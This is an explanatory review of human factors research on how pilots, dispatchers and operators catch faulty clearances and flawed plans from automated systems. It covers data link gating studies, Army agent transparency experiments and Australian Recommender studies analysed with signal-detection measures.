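When a clearance comes by radio, the pilot reads it back to the controller and enters it by hand. With *data link*, it arrives as a message on a cockpit screen. Either way, the instructions have to go into the flight management computer and the mode control panel, which holds the autopilot's current heading, speed and altitude targets.

*Gating* means loading the message straight into these devices, so that the pilot doesn't have to type it. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) describes NASA flight tests from 1990 in which a single button push loaded the message. In Hahn and Hansman's own simulator, the pilot needed two keystrokes to approve a clearance and put it into effect. All the data link systems proposed at the time used management by consent, because they required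 the pilot's authorisation before the aircraft would follow a new clearance.

The pilot approves the wording of a message, but the aircraft's behavior also depends on the software's rules, the autopilot's mode and whatever the crew programmed earlier, none of which are described in the message.

There is still a good case for gating, because typing also causes errors. In 1995, a controller cleared a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the flight management computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains. The crew had accepted an unexpected approach and were short of time, and Olson notes that they took almost a minute to realise they were going the wrong way. The aircraft crashed into a mountain. A clearance loaded by data link would presumably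 have identified the right point.

### Two kinds of conflict

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) uses the term *goal conflict* for a fault in the clearance itself. Some goal conflicts are impossible instructions, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. Others are inappropriate instructions because following them would break a regulation or another restriction on the flight. A pilot can detect either kind by comparing the message with information already available.

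In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out wrongly from the pilot's point of view. It may do less or more than the pilot expects, or do the job in an undesirable way. In the earlier example, it did more by deleting altitude restrictions after a runway change. The designers chose this rule because a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But the software can't distinguish that from a sidestep to a parallel runway, where the controller expects the aircraft to keep to the altitudes already assigned. The clearance doesn't mention altitude, so a pilot could reread it carefully and still miss the problem.

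Olson and Sarter found that pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. They attribute the failures to weak feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Pilots can catch a fault by noticing it in the feedback or by predicting it.

One way pilots can check the automation is to predict what it will do and see whether the result matches. This catches missing changes, because the pilot looks for them, but it can miss changes the pilot didn't expect. For example, if the automation enters a new runway but also deletes the altitudes, the pilot sees the expected runway on the display and has no reason to check the altitudes unless they already suspect a problem there.

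The other way is to notice the fault without having predicted it, which requires a display that draws attention to it. Cockpit displays often fail to do this, as the cluttered page in Olson's doctoral research did. According to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), pilots fail to detect 30–40% of changes in the autopilot's mode, even though a green box appears briefly around each one. Some pilots also wrongly believe that the vertical navigation modes always take their target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. Pilots who believe this will predict the wrong thing however carefully they think about a clearance.

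The comparison between goal and implementation conflicts is based on eight conflicts, and some may have been hard to spot for reasons specific to those conflicts.

### Time pressure, trust and experience

Time pressure significantly reduced the pilots' ability to detect problems with how the automation implemented clearances. Olson relates this to a review of decision making under time pressure, which found that people use less information or use it more superficially, and tend to stick with one strategy. Pilots have to read the message in any case, but working out what the software will do next is slow and easy to skip, so hurried pilots will probably drop that step first.

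*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson's 1999 dissertation) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. Pilots who assume that controllers don't make mistakes have little reason to examine their clearances. The effect of low trust in the automation does not fit well with the common idea that people miss automation's errors because they trust it too much. One possible explanation is that pilots who understand the automation poorly both distrust it and have trouble predicting it. If so, telling pilots to be more suspicious would not help them much, because they would still not know where to look for errors.

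Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours in the aircraft type were less likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system than those with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough of the automation's behaviour to make up for it. This is plausible, but the study had only 30 pilots, so there were few in each experience band, and Olson proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

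### How many faulty clearances pilots caught

Hahn and Hansman planted faulty clearances in an earlier experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and found that detection varied with the type of fault. Nine airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 757 and 767, averaging about 13,300 flight hours, each flew a series of descents towards airports in the north-eastern United States. Each descent included five changes to the clearance, two of which were unacceptable: one would have sent the aircraft into a thunderstorm, and the other contained a routing error.

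Some routing errors sent the pilot to the wrong starting point for an approach. At Baltimore, the clearance was for an approach to runway 33 Left but directed the aircraft to a point on the approach to runway 28. Others implied the wrong airport. A pilot bound for Washington National was told to expect runway 13, which exists at Harrisburg but not at National. The experimenters also tried routes that led away from the destination, but they left these out of the analysis because controllers often send aircraft on longer routes to space out traffic; one pilot remarked that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

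The experimenters varied how the clearance arrived (by voice, as text or drawn on the flight displays) and whether the pilot typed it into the flight management computer or the system loaded it automatically. The percentages below are correct rejection rates.

| Faulty clearances | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Into a thunderstorm | 96% |
| Routing errors | 55% |
| Routing errors, loaded automatically | 64% |
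| Routing errors, typed by the pilot | 42% |
| All faults, voice | 76% |
| All faults, text | 78% |
| All faults, graphic display | 91% |

The pilots missed three of 83 clearances into thunderstorms but nearly half of the 52 routing errors. The display showed the programmed route with weather radar, so they could see a storm in their path. To catch the error at Baltimore, they had to know or look up which approach the point belonged to. They also knew that controllers have reasons for routes that make little sense from a single cockpit, which gave them a reason to accept an odd route but not a clearance into a thunderstorm.

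Graphic clearances mainly helped pilots reject bad clearances sooner. Pilots rejected every graphic clearance into a thunderstorm as soon as they saw it, compared with 52% of the text ones and 56% of the spoken ones, though they caught nearly all the rest later in the procedure. The overall advantage of 91% over 78% was not statistically significant. Graphics also spread the clearance over several instruments, and pilots said that runway changes and altitude restrictions were hard to pick out. Hahn and Hansman suggest combining graphics with text. Olson and Sarter also compared text and graphic displays, but Olson does not list display type among the factors that contributed to poor detection. A drawing of the cleared route would do little to help a pilot facing an implementation conflict, because the fault is not in the cleared route.

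These rates have several limitations. Two of every five clearances were unacceptable, far more than a pilot would encounter in service. The scoring covered only the unacceptable clearances, so it is impossible to tell how much the pilots who caught more of them were just more willing to reject any clearance. Each scenario also moved on to a new clearance after a set time, which may have prevented some late detections.

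### Does automatic loading make pilots miss more?

Researchers worried that gating would make the pilot a passive observer. Hahn and Hansman designed their experiment partly because an earlier one at MIT, with six pilots and 60 faulty clearances, had produced hints of this. There, each way of delivering the clearance had its own fixed procedure, so nobody could separate the effects of loading and display.

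Their own results lean the other way, with pilots catching 64% of routing errors when the system loaded the clearance and 42% when they typed it in. The researchers suggest, as did several pilots, that typing drew attention away from where the clearance was sending them. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured automatic loading in two ways. The simulator's keyboard differed from a real cockpit's, which made typing harder than it should have been. Voice clearances, which had the lowest detection rate, also made up half of the combinations with typing but only a third of those with automatic loading.

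Olson found harm from gating in a different situation. Pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. They also knew less about the aircraft's current state. When it began to climb, some responded late or started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they thought was faulty even though it was doing what they had approved.

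The type of fault may explain why the two experiments differ. A pilot who sets an altitude by hand has to work with the wrong number, and will probably stop and think if a descent requires turning the selector upwards. Typing the name of a navigation point, however, doesn't show the pilot that the point belongs to another runway's approach. The pilots who sketched routes around storms benefited from manual work for a similar reason. Manual entry seems worth keeping where it makes the reviewer work with the information that reveals the fault, but elsewhere it may only take up time.

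Hand entry also does not prevent the runway problem, because the flight management computer deletes the altitudes whether the pilot types the new runway or loads it.

### Authority without knowledge

The pilots in the simulator had the control that airline pilots value in management by consent, since they could refuse any clearance and the automation did not act until they approved. But they often approved actions they would presumably have refused if they had understood them, so their consent was not informed in the medical or legal sense.

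Olson argues that a machine limits a pilot's authority whenever it is too complex for the pilot to judge its proposals, even if the pilot has a button to reject them. He expects people in this position either to accept the machine's actions blindly or to interfere with correct ones. Blind acceptance (misuse) and needless interference (disuse) would then have the same cause, and a designer could not fix one by encouraging the other.

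Pilots who object to a plan still have to correct it, for example by restoring the deleted altitudes during a busy descent. In a study cited by Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft reported problems with overriding the automation, and more than 75% of those problems concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

Airlines commonly have one pilot confirm what the other has entered, but Olson cites research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors. Both pilots see the same displays and understand the automation in much the same way, so they tend to miss the same errors.

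### Proposed remedies

Most of Olson's design proposals aim to make the automation's next actions visible before the pilot is committed to them. Displays should show what the system will do and why, especially when it changes mode, and should use colour, brightness or sound to draw attention to what matters. A side view of the planned descent would be easier to check than a page of numbers. For the runway change, the display would show the old and new descent paths together and mark the altitudes about to be deleted, so that the pilot would not need to know the deletion rule in advance.

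He also discusses the "agenda manager", experimental software that infers the pilot's goals from what the pilot says and does, then checks whether they conflict with the automation's. He considered it only partly successful at the time. It could in principle detect an implementation conflict that the pilot had not thought of, but it depends on inferring the goals correctly.

Olson recommends procedures that focus on errors while the crew is still instructing the automation, because later monitoring works poorly, and that allow enough time for this. He also suggests having controllers and dispatchers check for errors, since they don't share the cockpit's view of the situation. For training, he proposes desktop simulators, on which pilots can experience unexpected automation behavior inexpensively.

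Data link is now in routine use, and crews still report trouble of this kind. *CPDLC Gotcha* (2023), an article from OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and dispatchers, covers a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about crews departing from clearances they had received by data link. One pilot commented that the "load" prompt in his aircraft does not load a new departure route, an implementation conflict in which the automation does less than the pilot would expect. On North Atlantic routes, a crew that answers a request to confirm its route before loading the new one sends the controller the old route. The FAA advises crews to load the route, check it against the clearance and only then confirm it. This lets the crew check what the computer has actually stored, but someone still has to compare the two point by point.

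### A planner that recommends where to divert

NASA has tested a more open display with software that recommends an airport when a flight can't continue to its destination. In Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2017), *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, four dispatchers and two airline pilots monitored up to 30 aircraft from a ground station and chose about six diversions in each of two 50-minute sessions. The software ranked possible airports by factors such as weather, fuel, distance and available services.

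In one session, reviewers saw a table showing how each airport did on each factor, along with how heavily the planner weighted that factor. They could change the weights and run the search again. For a sick passenger, the planner gave most weight to medical care and arrival time. In one example, it ranked Cheyenne ahead of Denver, which was closer to the aircraft, because a trauma centre lay three nautical miles from Cheyenne's airport. A reviewer who thought arriving sooner mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time and see whether the recommendation changed. In the other session, reviewers had no table or adjustable weights but could still read a short explanation for each airport they selected.

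All six preferred the fuller version. Their confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions rose from 6.3 to 7.8 on a nine-point scale, a statistically significant increase despite the small sample. Their ratings of how acceptable the planner's recommendations were rose from 5.3 to 6.7, which was not significant. They still didn't want the planner to decide for them, and one said it "needs some TLC to be trusted".

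The paper reports only these opinions, and the team published the behavioural data separately. The extra confidence may have been justified, because the reviewers could now correct a weighting that didn't suit the emergency. But the table would help much less if the planner's designers had left out a factor or if the distance to a hospital was wrong, and the recommendation would look just as well supported. The fuller version also came with electronic checklists, so the ratings can't show which feature made the reviewers more confident. An experiment to test whether the table made them better judges of the planner would have to include diversions where the planner's first choice was wrong, and count how often people rejected that choice with and without the table.

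## US Army experiments on how much a planning agent should explain

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory ran experiments with software that plans routes and missions for uncrewed vehicles. They varied how much the software explained, made some of its plans wrong, and counted how often people accepted and rejected the plans. Giving reasons often helped people catch wrong plans, but in one experiment, adding a single detail to the reasons undid most of the benefit.

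### What the agent intends, why, and what it expects

The experiments draw on a three-level model of *transparency*, meaning displayed information about what the machine intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen and colleagues adapted the levels from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, or how well a person grasps what is going on around them. In that account, people perceive the elements of a situation, work out what these mean together, and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues asked what a display would have to show about a planning *agent* (the software that proposes the plan) to support each step.

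Suppose an unknown boat approaches a naval base in fog. The agent proposes sending an uncrewed boat to identify it, although an uncrewed aircraft could get there sooner. This plan is invented, but the dashed line and icons follow designs that Chen and colleagues describe.

| Level | What it covers | What the display might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent intends | A dashed line on the map from the uncrewed boat to the unknown one, with the goal "identify" |
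| 2 | Why it chose this | A large but faint icon for the aircraft, which would arrive first but can't see through fog, and a smaller, solid icon for the boat |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Arrival in nine minutes, enough fuel to return, and a good chance of identifying the vessel, though less certain if the fog thickens |

A reviewer who sees only the dashed line might reject the plan because the aircraft is faster. The icons show at a glance why the agent did not choose the aircraft.

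According to Chen and colleagues, a reviewer who is short of time may need only the intention and the expected outcome, rather than all three levels. But the experiments on vehicle teams added the levels cumulatively, so they can't show whether predictions would have helped without the reasons.

Chen and colleagues want people to accept sound plans and reject faulty ones, with a level of trust that matches the agent's reliability. They don't expect transparency always to increase trust, because a person who learns more about an unreliable system should trust it less. A higher trust rating therefore isn't a success in itself.

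The explanation also differs from the computation behind the plan. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes the planning system on which the laboratory based its vehicle-team experiments. The operator could not see how the system processed information and instead compared the options by trade-offs such as fuel use and time to the target. A reviewer in this position can check only a summary that designers have chosen.

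### Plan A and plan B

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with a team of uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed 24 missions in three blocks of eight. The display showed only the agent's intention in one block, the intention and the reasons in another, and both of these plus the expected outcomes and their uncertainty in the remaining block. Plan A was wrong in three missions of every block, so the agent was right in 15 of the 24 missions, or 63%.

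Barnes and colleagues reported less misuse and disuse when participants saw the agent's reasons as well as its intention, meaning that the rates of correct rejection and correct acceptance were both higher. Both rates were highest when the display also included expected outcomes.

Because both rates rose, sensitivity (d′) must have increased, meaning that participants had become better at telling the plans apart and not just more willing to agree.

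The experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size for any one person. Each participant saw only three wrong plans at each level, and wrong plans were again far more common than they would be with a reliable system.

The extra information did not increase workload or response time, although earlier research had found that transparency increased both. This may be because a person who wants to check plan A without an explanation has to work out why the agent preferred it, and reading the explanation may take no longer than guessing.

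Trust also rose with each level, even though the agent was wrong equally often at all of them. This partly conflicts with the idea that trust should follow reliability. Participants may have been right to trust the fuller version more, because they could use it more successfully. But they also rated the agent's own decision-making ability more highly, though it had not changed. An operator with this impression could be poorly prepared to catch a later mistake that the agent's explanation didn't expose.

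### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Mercado and colleagues had put predictions and uncertainty into the same level, so nobody could tell which had helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) separated them in a follow-up, also published as the journal article *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). The task was again to defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. The simplest display showed the agent's intentions and reasons, the second added predictions, and the third also showed uncertainty, including what the agent had assumed where information was missing.

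People performed best with the fullest display. Barnes and colleagues write that the improvement was most evident in correct rejections, though correct acceptances showed the same trend. It makes sense that disclosing uncertainty would help most with rejections. If the display shows that the agent assumed clear weather, a reviewer who then reads a report of fog knows which part of the plan to doubt.

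But the follow-up does not fully isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, because the statistically reliable gain was between the simplest and fullest displays, which also differed in predictions. The experiment also had no condition with intentions alone, so it can't confirm that reasons helped.

Showing uncertainty had some drawbacks. Participants took longer to decide with the fullest display, although they did not report a higher workload. Stowers and colleagues found that perceived usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, even as performance improved and people relied more on key parts of the interface. Designers who chose between the displays by asking users which one they preferred could easily have picked the one that led to more mistakes. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which brings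 together two of the laboratory's studies, reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty.

Showing uncertainty helped less in the laboratory's work on a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Barnes and colleagues report that showing the robot's reasons increased trust in it, but showing its uncertainty did not. In a later experiment, showing predictions improved trust and situation awareness, and showing uncertainty again brought no further improvement. These results are compatible with the gain in correct rejections, because a person can get better at spotting an agent's mistakes without trusting it more. They suggest that the value of showing uncertainty depends on the task and on how it is displayed.

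The research that Chen and colleagues reviewed on displaying uncertainty is also inconsistent. They recommend ranges and graphics over numerical probabilities, which people often misread. They also advise military display designers to present a plan's chance of success instead of its chance of failure, because people who are trying to avoid a loss tend to take bigger risks. That advice might not suit a reviewer whose job is to find faults, because a doubtful plan may well be easier to approve when it is described as "90% likely to succeed" than as "10% likely to fail."

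### Messages that gave the mistake away

In the experiments with plans A and B, the agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participants had. Participants received messages about new intelligence or a change in what the commander wanted, and in three of every eight missions this information made plan B the better choice. They had to work out how the message affected the plans, but did not have to find the decisive fact themselves.

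An explanation is especially useful for making this connection. Suppose the agent recommends plan A because its vehicle is hard to detect, and the reviewer then receives a message that speed matters more than secrecy. A reviewer who sees only the proposed route has to work out what the message means for each plan. If the display also gives secrecy as the reason for choosing plan A, the reviewer can see immediately that the reason no longer holds.

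This is a realistic part of plan review, because people often know things that a planner doesn't. But it leaves out errors in the explanation itself, such as a miscalculated arrival time, which no message would contradict. The gains in these experiments therefore don't show that transparency helps people find a planner's own mistakes. In some later Australian experiments, transparency did not improve correct rejection.

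Participants also had an alternative plan ready on the screen, unlike the airline pilots who doubted the computer's route around a storm. The experiments therefore measured how well people chose between two plans, not how well they could repair a bad one.

### Reasons for a convoy's detours

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, made the decisive fact harder to use by placing it in a stream of other messages. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. Icons on a map marked possible hazards ahead, such as fog, heavy traffic or an improvised explosive device (IED). An agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, and participants either accepted each one or kept to the original route.

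Over three missions of about half an hour each, RoboLeader suggested 18 detours, six of them wrong. A commander sent messages confirming that a hazard was real or reporting that it had cleared, but messages of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to answer questions about the mission and look for threats on the vehicles' cameras. The decision itself was not very hurried, though, because they had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion and the simulation then paused until they decided.

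The researchers ran two experiments, each with 60 people averaging about 21 years old, whom they recruited through a university. They randomly assigned 20 people to each version of RoboLeader's messages:

- *No reason:* RoboLeader only recommended a detour.
- *Short reason:* It also named the hazard, for example a possible IED.
- *Reason and time:* It also gave the time since it had received the information, such as one, four or six hours.

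In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested detour, and RoboLeader's explanations covered every hazard and how much weight RoboLeader had given each one.

The rates below come from the average number of errors in each group. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they were calculated as if each group were one reviewer, although people within the groups differed widely.

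| | Correct rejection rate | Correct acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no reason | 46% | 93% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Experiment 1: short reason | 81% | 91% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Experiment 1: reason and time | 56% | 94% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Experiment 2: no reason | 83% | 69% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2: short reason | 85% | 68% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Experiment 2: reason and time | 75% | 74% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

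Five more people fell asleep during their sessions, three in the first experiment and two in the second. The researchers excluded them, so the rates cover only reviewers who stayed awake.

In the first experiment, people accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions when they saw no reason and 1.14 when they saw a short one (p = 0.001). With the short reason, they rejected hardly any more of the sound suggestions, so it mostly helped them tell good detours from bad ones.

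All three groups already had the information they needed to choose correctly without RoboLeader. A short reason probably helped by telling people which piece of that information to check. For example, if RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible IED, but the commander has said that the road is clear of IEDs, the reason no longer holds. Someone who sees only "detour recommended" has to remember both which hazard is ahead and what the commander said about it, while also watching the cameras. The benefit may have varied between people, since among those who saw short reasons, people who did well on a test of mentally rotating objects made better route decisions overall than those who did poorly.

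### Whether the people who accepted everything were complacent

Wright and colleagues describe accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, but the count of wrong acceptances doesn't reveal why people agreed.

Participants in the first experiment had a fairly good reason to agree, because the researchers had told them that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. As far as they knew, accepting an unnecessary detour added no danger, while rejecting a necessary one sent the convoy towards a hazard, so someone who was unsure could sensibly have accepted every detour.

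Some people did behave as if they were following such a rule. Six of the 20 people who saw no reasons accepted all six wrong suggestions, and only two accepted none of them. Wright and colleagues conclude that this group did no better than chance, because half its members accepted more than three wrong suggestions and half three or fewer. But people who accept every suggestion aren't guessing, and the average doesn't distinguish them from the people who were checking.

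The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. In the first experiment, scores did not predict how many wrong suggestions participants rejected. This result does not support the complacency label, but it is only weak evidence against complacency, since such questionnaires may predict behaviour poorly.

A quick decision can mean that a person didn't check the agent's suggestion, or that an explanation made it easier to check. Wright and colleagues suggest that quick decisions may be a sign of too little thought. But people who saw short reasons accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, even though they took less time when they did accept one (about six seconds, compared with eight).

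### Why adding the time of the report made things worse

Adding the time of the report raised the number of wrong suggestions people accepted from 1.14 to 2.65 out of six (p = 0.016). This undid roughly 70% of the improvement from the short reason. The small addition was useful in principle. If RoboLeader's hazard report is six hours old and the commander has just said the hazard has cleared, the report's age is a good reason to reject the detour.

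Wright and colleagues think the time was ambiguous. They had told participants what it meant but not how to use it, and they infer that people who were unsure what to make of it deferred to the agent. This is plausible, but they did not measure how ambiguous people found the time, and they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. They had predicted that more information would make people accept more wrong suggestions, but they expected the cause to be overload.

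Overload does not explain the results well. People who saw the time took no longer to decide than people who saw only a short reason. They also rated the time pressure lower (46 against 62 out of 100), were less frustrated (34 against 49), and answered more questions correctly about what was happening around the convoy. The differences in time pressure and frustration did not meet the strict threshold the researchers set for testing several ratings at once, but they still count against overload. Wright and colleagues suggest that these people may have paid more attention to their surroundings by neglecting the route decisions, which could be true but is a different explanation from ambiguity.

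Another possibility is that the time made RoboLeader more persuasive. A suggestion with a time attached looks as if it came from a proper intelligence report, even if the reader never thinks about how old the report is. This would explain why people who saw the time reported more trust in the agent than those who saw only a short reason (62 against 54 on a scale up to 84). It would also fit the shift in response bias (c) towards agreement with the agent in both experiments.

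Two further tests could help separate these explanations. If people were confused about how to use the time, a few minutes of training should remove most of the harm. If the time persuaded them by making the information seem current, they should have accepted more wrong suggestions when the report was one hour old than when it was six hours old. If showing any time made the suggestion look official, the report's age should have made little difference.

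The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence for it comes mainly from a comparison between two groups of 20 people. In the second experiment, too, people who saw the time accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't (1.50 against 0.90), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When the map showed hazards on both routes

People caught far more wrong suggestions in the second experiment, even when the agent gave no reasons. Without reasons, the correct rejection rate rose from 46% to 83%. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency, and the increase seems to support them.

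But people also rejected sound suggestions much more often. When the agent gave no reasons, they wrongly refused 31% of the sound detours, compared with 7% in the first experiment. Their d′ hardly changed, while c shifted from clearly favouring agreement to slightly favouring refusal. So the extra hazards on the map seem to have made people more reluctant to take detours, without making them much better at judging which to take. Wright (2016) also notes in her dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, that people rejected more recommendations when they had more information about the surroundings, whatever level of reasoning they saw.

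A simple explanation for the change is that the map showed hazards in the second experiment, while in the first it never showed a reason to avoid a detour. The two experiments also used different volunteers, which could account for some of the difference.

A higher correct rejection rate did not necessarily make the convoy safer, because refusing a sound detour keeps the convoy on a dangerous road. People in the second experiment made the right choice on about 13 of the 18 suggestions, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 12 right. In the first experiment, people who saw short reasons got nearly 16 right.

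In the second experiment, giving reasons made no reliable difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. RoboLeader's explanations were now much longer and mostly described hazards already on the map. They also listed several considerations with different weights, which are harder to compare with a commander's message than a single named hazard. People took about four seconds longer to decide on wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, and those who saw the time of the report spotted fewer threats on the cameras than the other two groups. People with lower working memory capacity tended to accept more wrong suggestions, which would make sense if they found it hard to combine so much information, but working memory capacity accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people.

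A cautious conclusion from the experiments is that a reason helps when it points the reviewer to a fact that can confirm or contradict the plan. A list of everything the agent considered may not do this. The experiments don't quite show that explanations should be short, because the explanations in the second experiment differed in content as well as length, and the map had also changed.

### Trust ratings and the agent's tone

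In the first convoy experiment, people who saw short reasons caught the most wrong suggestions but gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability. This fits the prediction by Chen and colleagues that people who understand an unreliable agent may trust it less. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so some distrust was reasonable. In the experiment with plans A and B, however, Mercado and colleagues found that trust and performance rose together. In the follow-up, people performed better with a display they found less usable. Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to which display will help them catch errors.

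Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2023), in *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*, ask how an agent that helps to manage uncrewed vehicles should "speak its mind". An agent that compliments its user might earn better ratings without changing which plans the user accepts, or it might make the user more reluctant to refuse a plan. Because a compliment gives the user no information about whether the plan is sound, if tone alone changes how often people accept plans, it should mainly shift their response bias.

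## Australian experiments on transparent advice and wrong recommendations

In the Army experiments with plans A and B, the agent erred because it lacked information that the reviewer received in a message. Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have studied an agent that overlooks or miscalculates information already on the map, and no message reveals the error. In most of their experiments, a more detailed display led people to accept more of the sound plans but not to reject more of the faulty ones.

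### One mission on two displays

The two-vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had each of its 131 students complete 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency display. The low-transparency display had a table showing how heavily the Recommender weighted arrival time, discoverability and fuel, with taller rows for heavier weights. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, and three bar graphs of its calculations. Above the bars, the display showed symbols for the conditions the Recommender had taken into account and the amounts it had added or subtracted. A green outline marked the better score.

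Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight, enough to decide the mission. The aircraft would arrive in 20 minutes and the ground vehicle in 25, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 10 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The numbers are invented, but the errors work as they did in the experiment.

| What the Recommender does with the storm | High-transparency graph for the aircraft | Plan A |
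|---|---|---|
| Counts it correctly | Storm symbol, +10, total 30 | Ground vehicle (right) |
| Misses it | No storm symbol, total 20 | Aircraft (wrong) |
| Miscalculates it badly | Storm symbol, +3, total 23 | Aircraft (wrong) |
| Miscalculates it slightly | Storm symbol, +7, total 27 | Ground vehicle (right) |

A reviewer could find any of these errors by comparing the graph with the map. A miscalculation put two conflicting numbers on the screen, while an omission left only a gap above a bar. Each map had four symbols, but only one to three of them were on a vehicle's path, so the reviewer also had to work out which symbols should appear on the graph.

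The low-transparency display showed no arithmetic to check, so the reviewer had to notice the storm, add 10 to 20 and compare the result with 25. Both displays contained everything needed to choose the right vehicle, but the high-transparency display also showed where the Recommender had gone wrong.

### Fewer sound plans rejected, but no more faulty ones

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
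|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejection. (The original paper swapped the two correct acceptance rates, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) fixed in *Correction*.) In 100 missions with 75 sound plans and 25 faulty ones, the average participant wrongly rejected about seven sound plans with high transparency and ten or eleven with low transparency. With either display, the average participant caught about 18 of the faulty plans and accepted about seven.

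It may seem odd that people became better at telling sound plans from faulty ones without catching more of the faulty ones. Take the earlier hypothetical reviewer, who accepts 90% of sound plans, rejects 60% of faulty ones and has a d′ of about 1.53. Suppose a new display raises the correct acceptance rate to 96% and leaves the correct rejection rate unchanged. Then

d′ = z(0.96) − z(0.40) = 1.75 + 0.25 = 2.00

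With 150 sound plans and 50 faulty ones, this reviewer now wrongly rejects 6 sound plans instead of 15, but still accepts 20 faulty ones. d′ rises only because the reviewer accepts more sound plans. Response bias moves from −0.51 to −0.75, further towards agreement.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the experiment, where participants became readier to accept plans as their d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Their improvement consisted entirely of rejecting fewer sound plans. The signal-detection model implies that their correct rejection rate would have risen by about five percentage points if their cut-off had stayed at −0.25.

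That may have been reasonable. With one faulty plan for every three sound ones, the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions is about −0.61 at the lower d′ and −0.51 at the higher one. The participants' averages were −0.25 and −0.39, so high transparency brought them closer to the best cut-off for accuracy, and the researchers paid a bonus for good performance. But where missed faults have serious consequences, reviewers would do better to use an improved display to catch more of them.

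Participants also varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation of the correct rejection rate was about 20 percentage points with either display, so some participants caught nearly all the faulty plans while others caught about half or fewer.

### Labels for how confident the Recommender was

For 67 of the students, the Recommender also labelled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60% of the time. Participants were told these figures during training. Each label appeared on half the missions. The researchers thought the "somewhat confident" label might prompt people to study the graphs when a mistake was most likely.

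Students who saw the labels did no better overall than the 64 who didn't. Their correct acceptance rate was 89%, compared with 88%, and their correct rejection rate was 72%, compared with 73%. But the rates for each kind of advice show that they did pay attention to the labels.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance, low transparency | 85% | 89% |
| Correct acceptance, high transparency | 89% | 93% |
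| Correct rejection, low transparency | 74% | 62% |
| Correct rejection, high transparency | 75% | 67% |
| d′, both displays | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c, both displays | −0.23 | −0.53 |

People agreed with the Recommender more when its advice was labelled high-confidence, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) did not reliably change, so the labels only shifted their threshold for agreeing. High transparency did not reduce this effect.

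People's cut-off for the somewhat confident advice was almost ideal (−0.23, against a calculated best value of −0.22). For the highly confident advice, their cut-off was −0.53, while the best value was about −1.22. Using the labels perfectly would have raised their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, while lowering the correct rejection rate for highly confident advice from about 64% to 37%.

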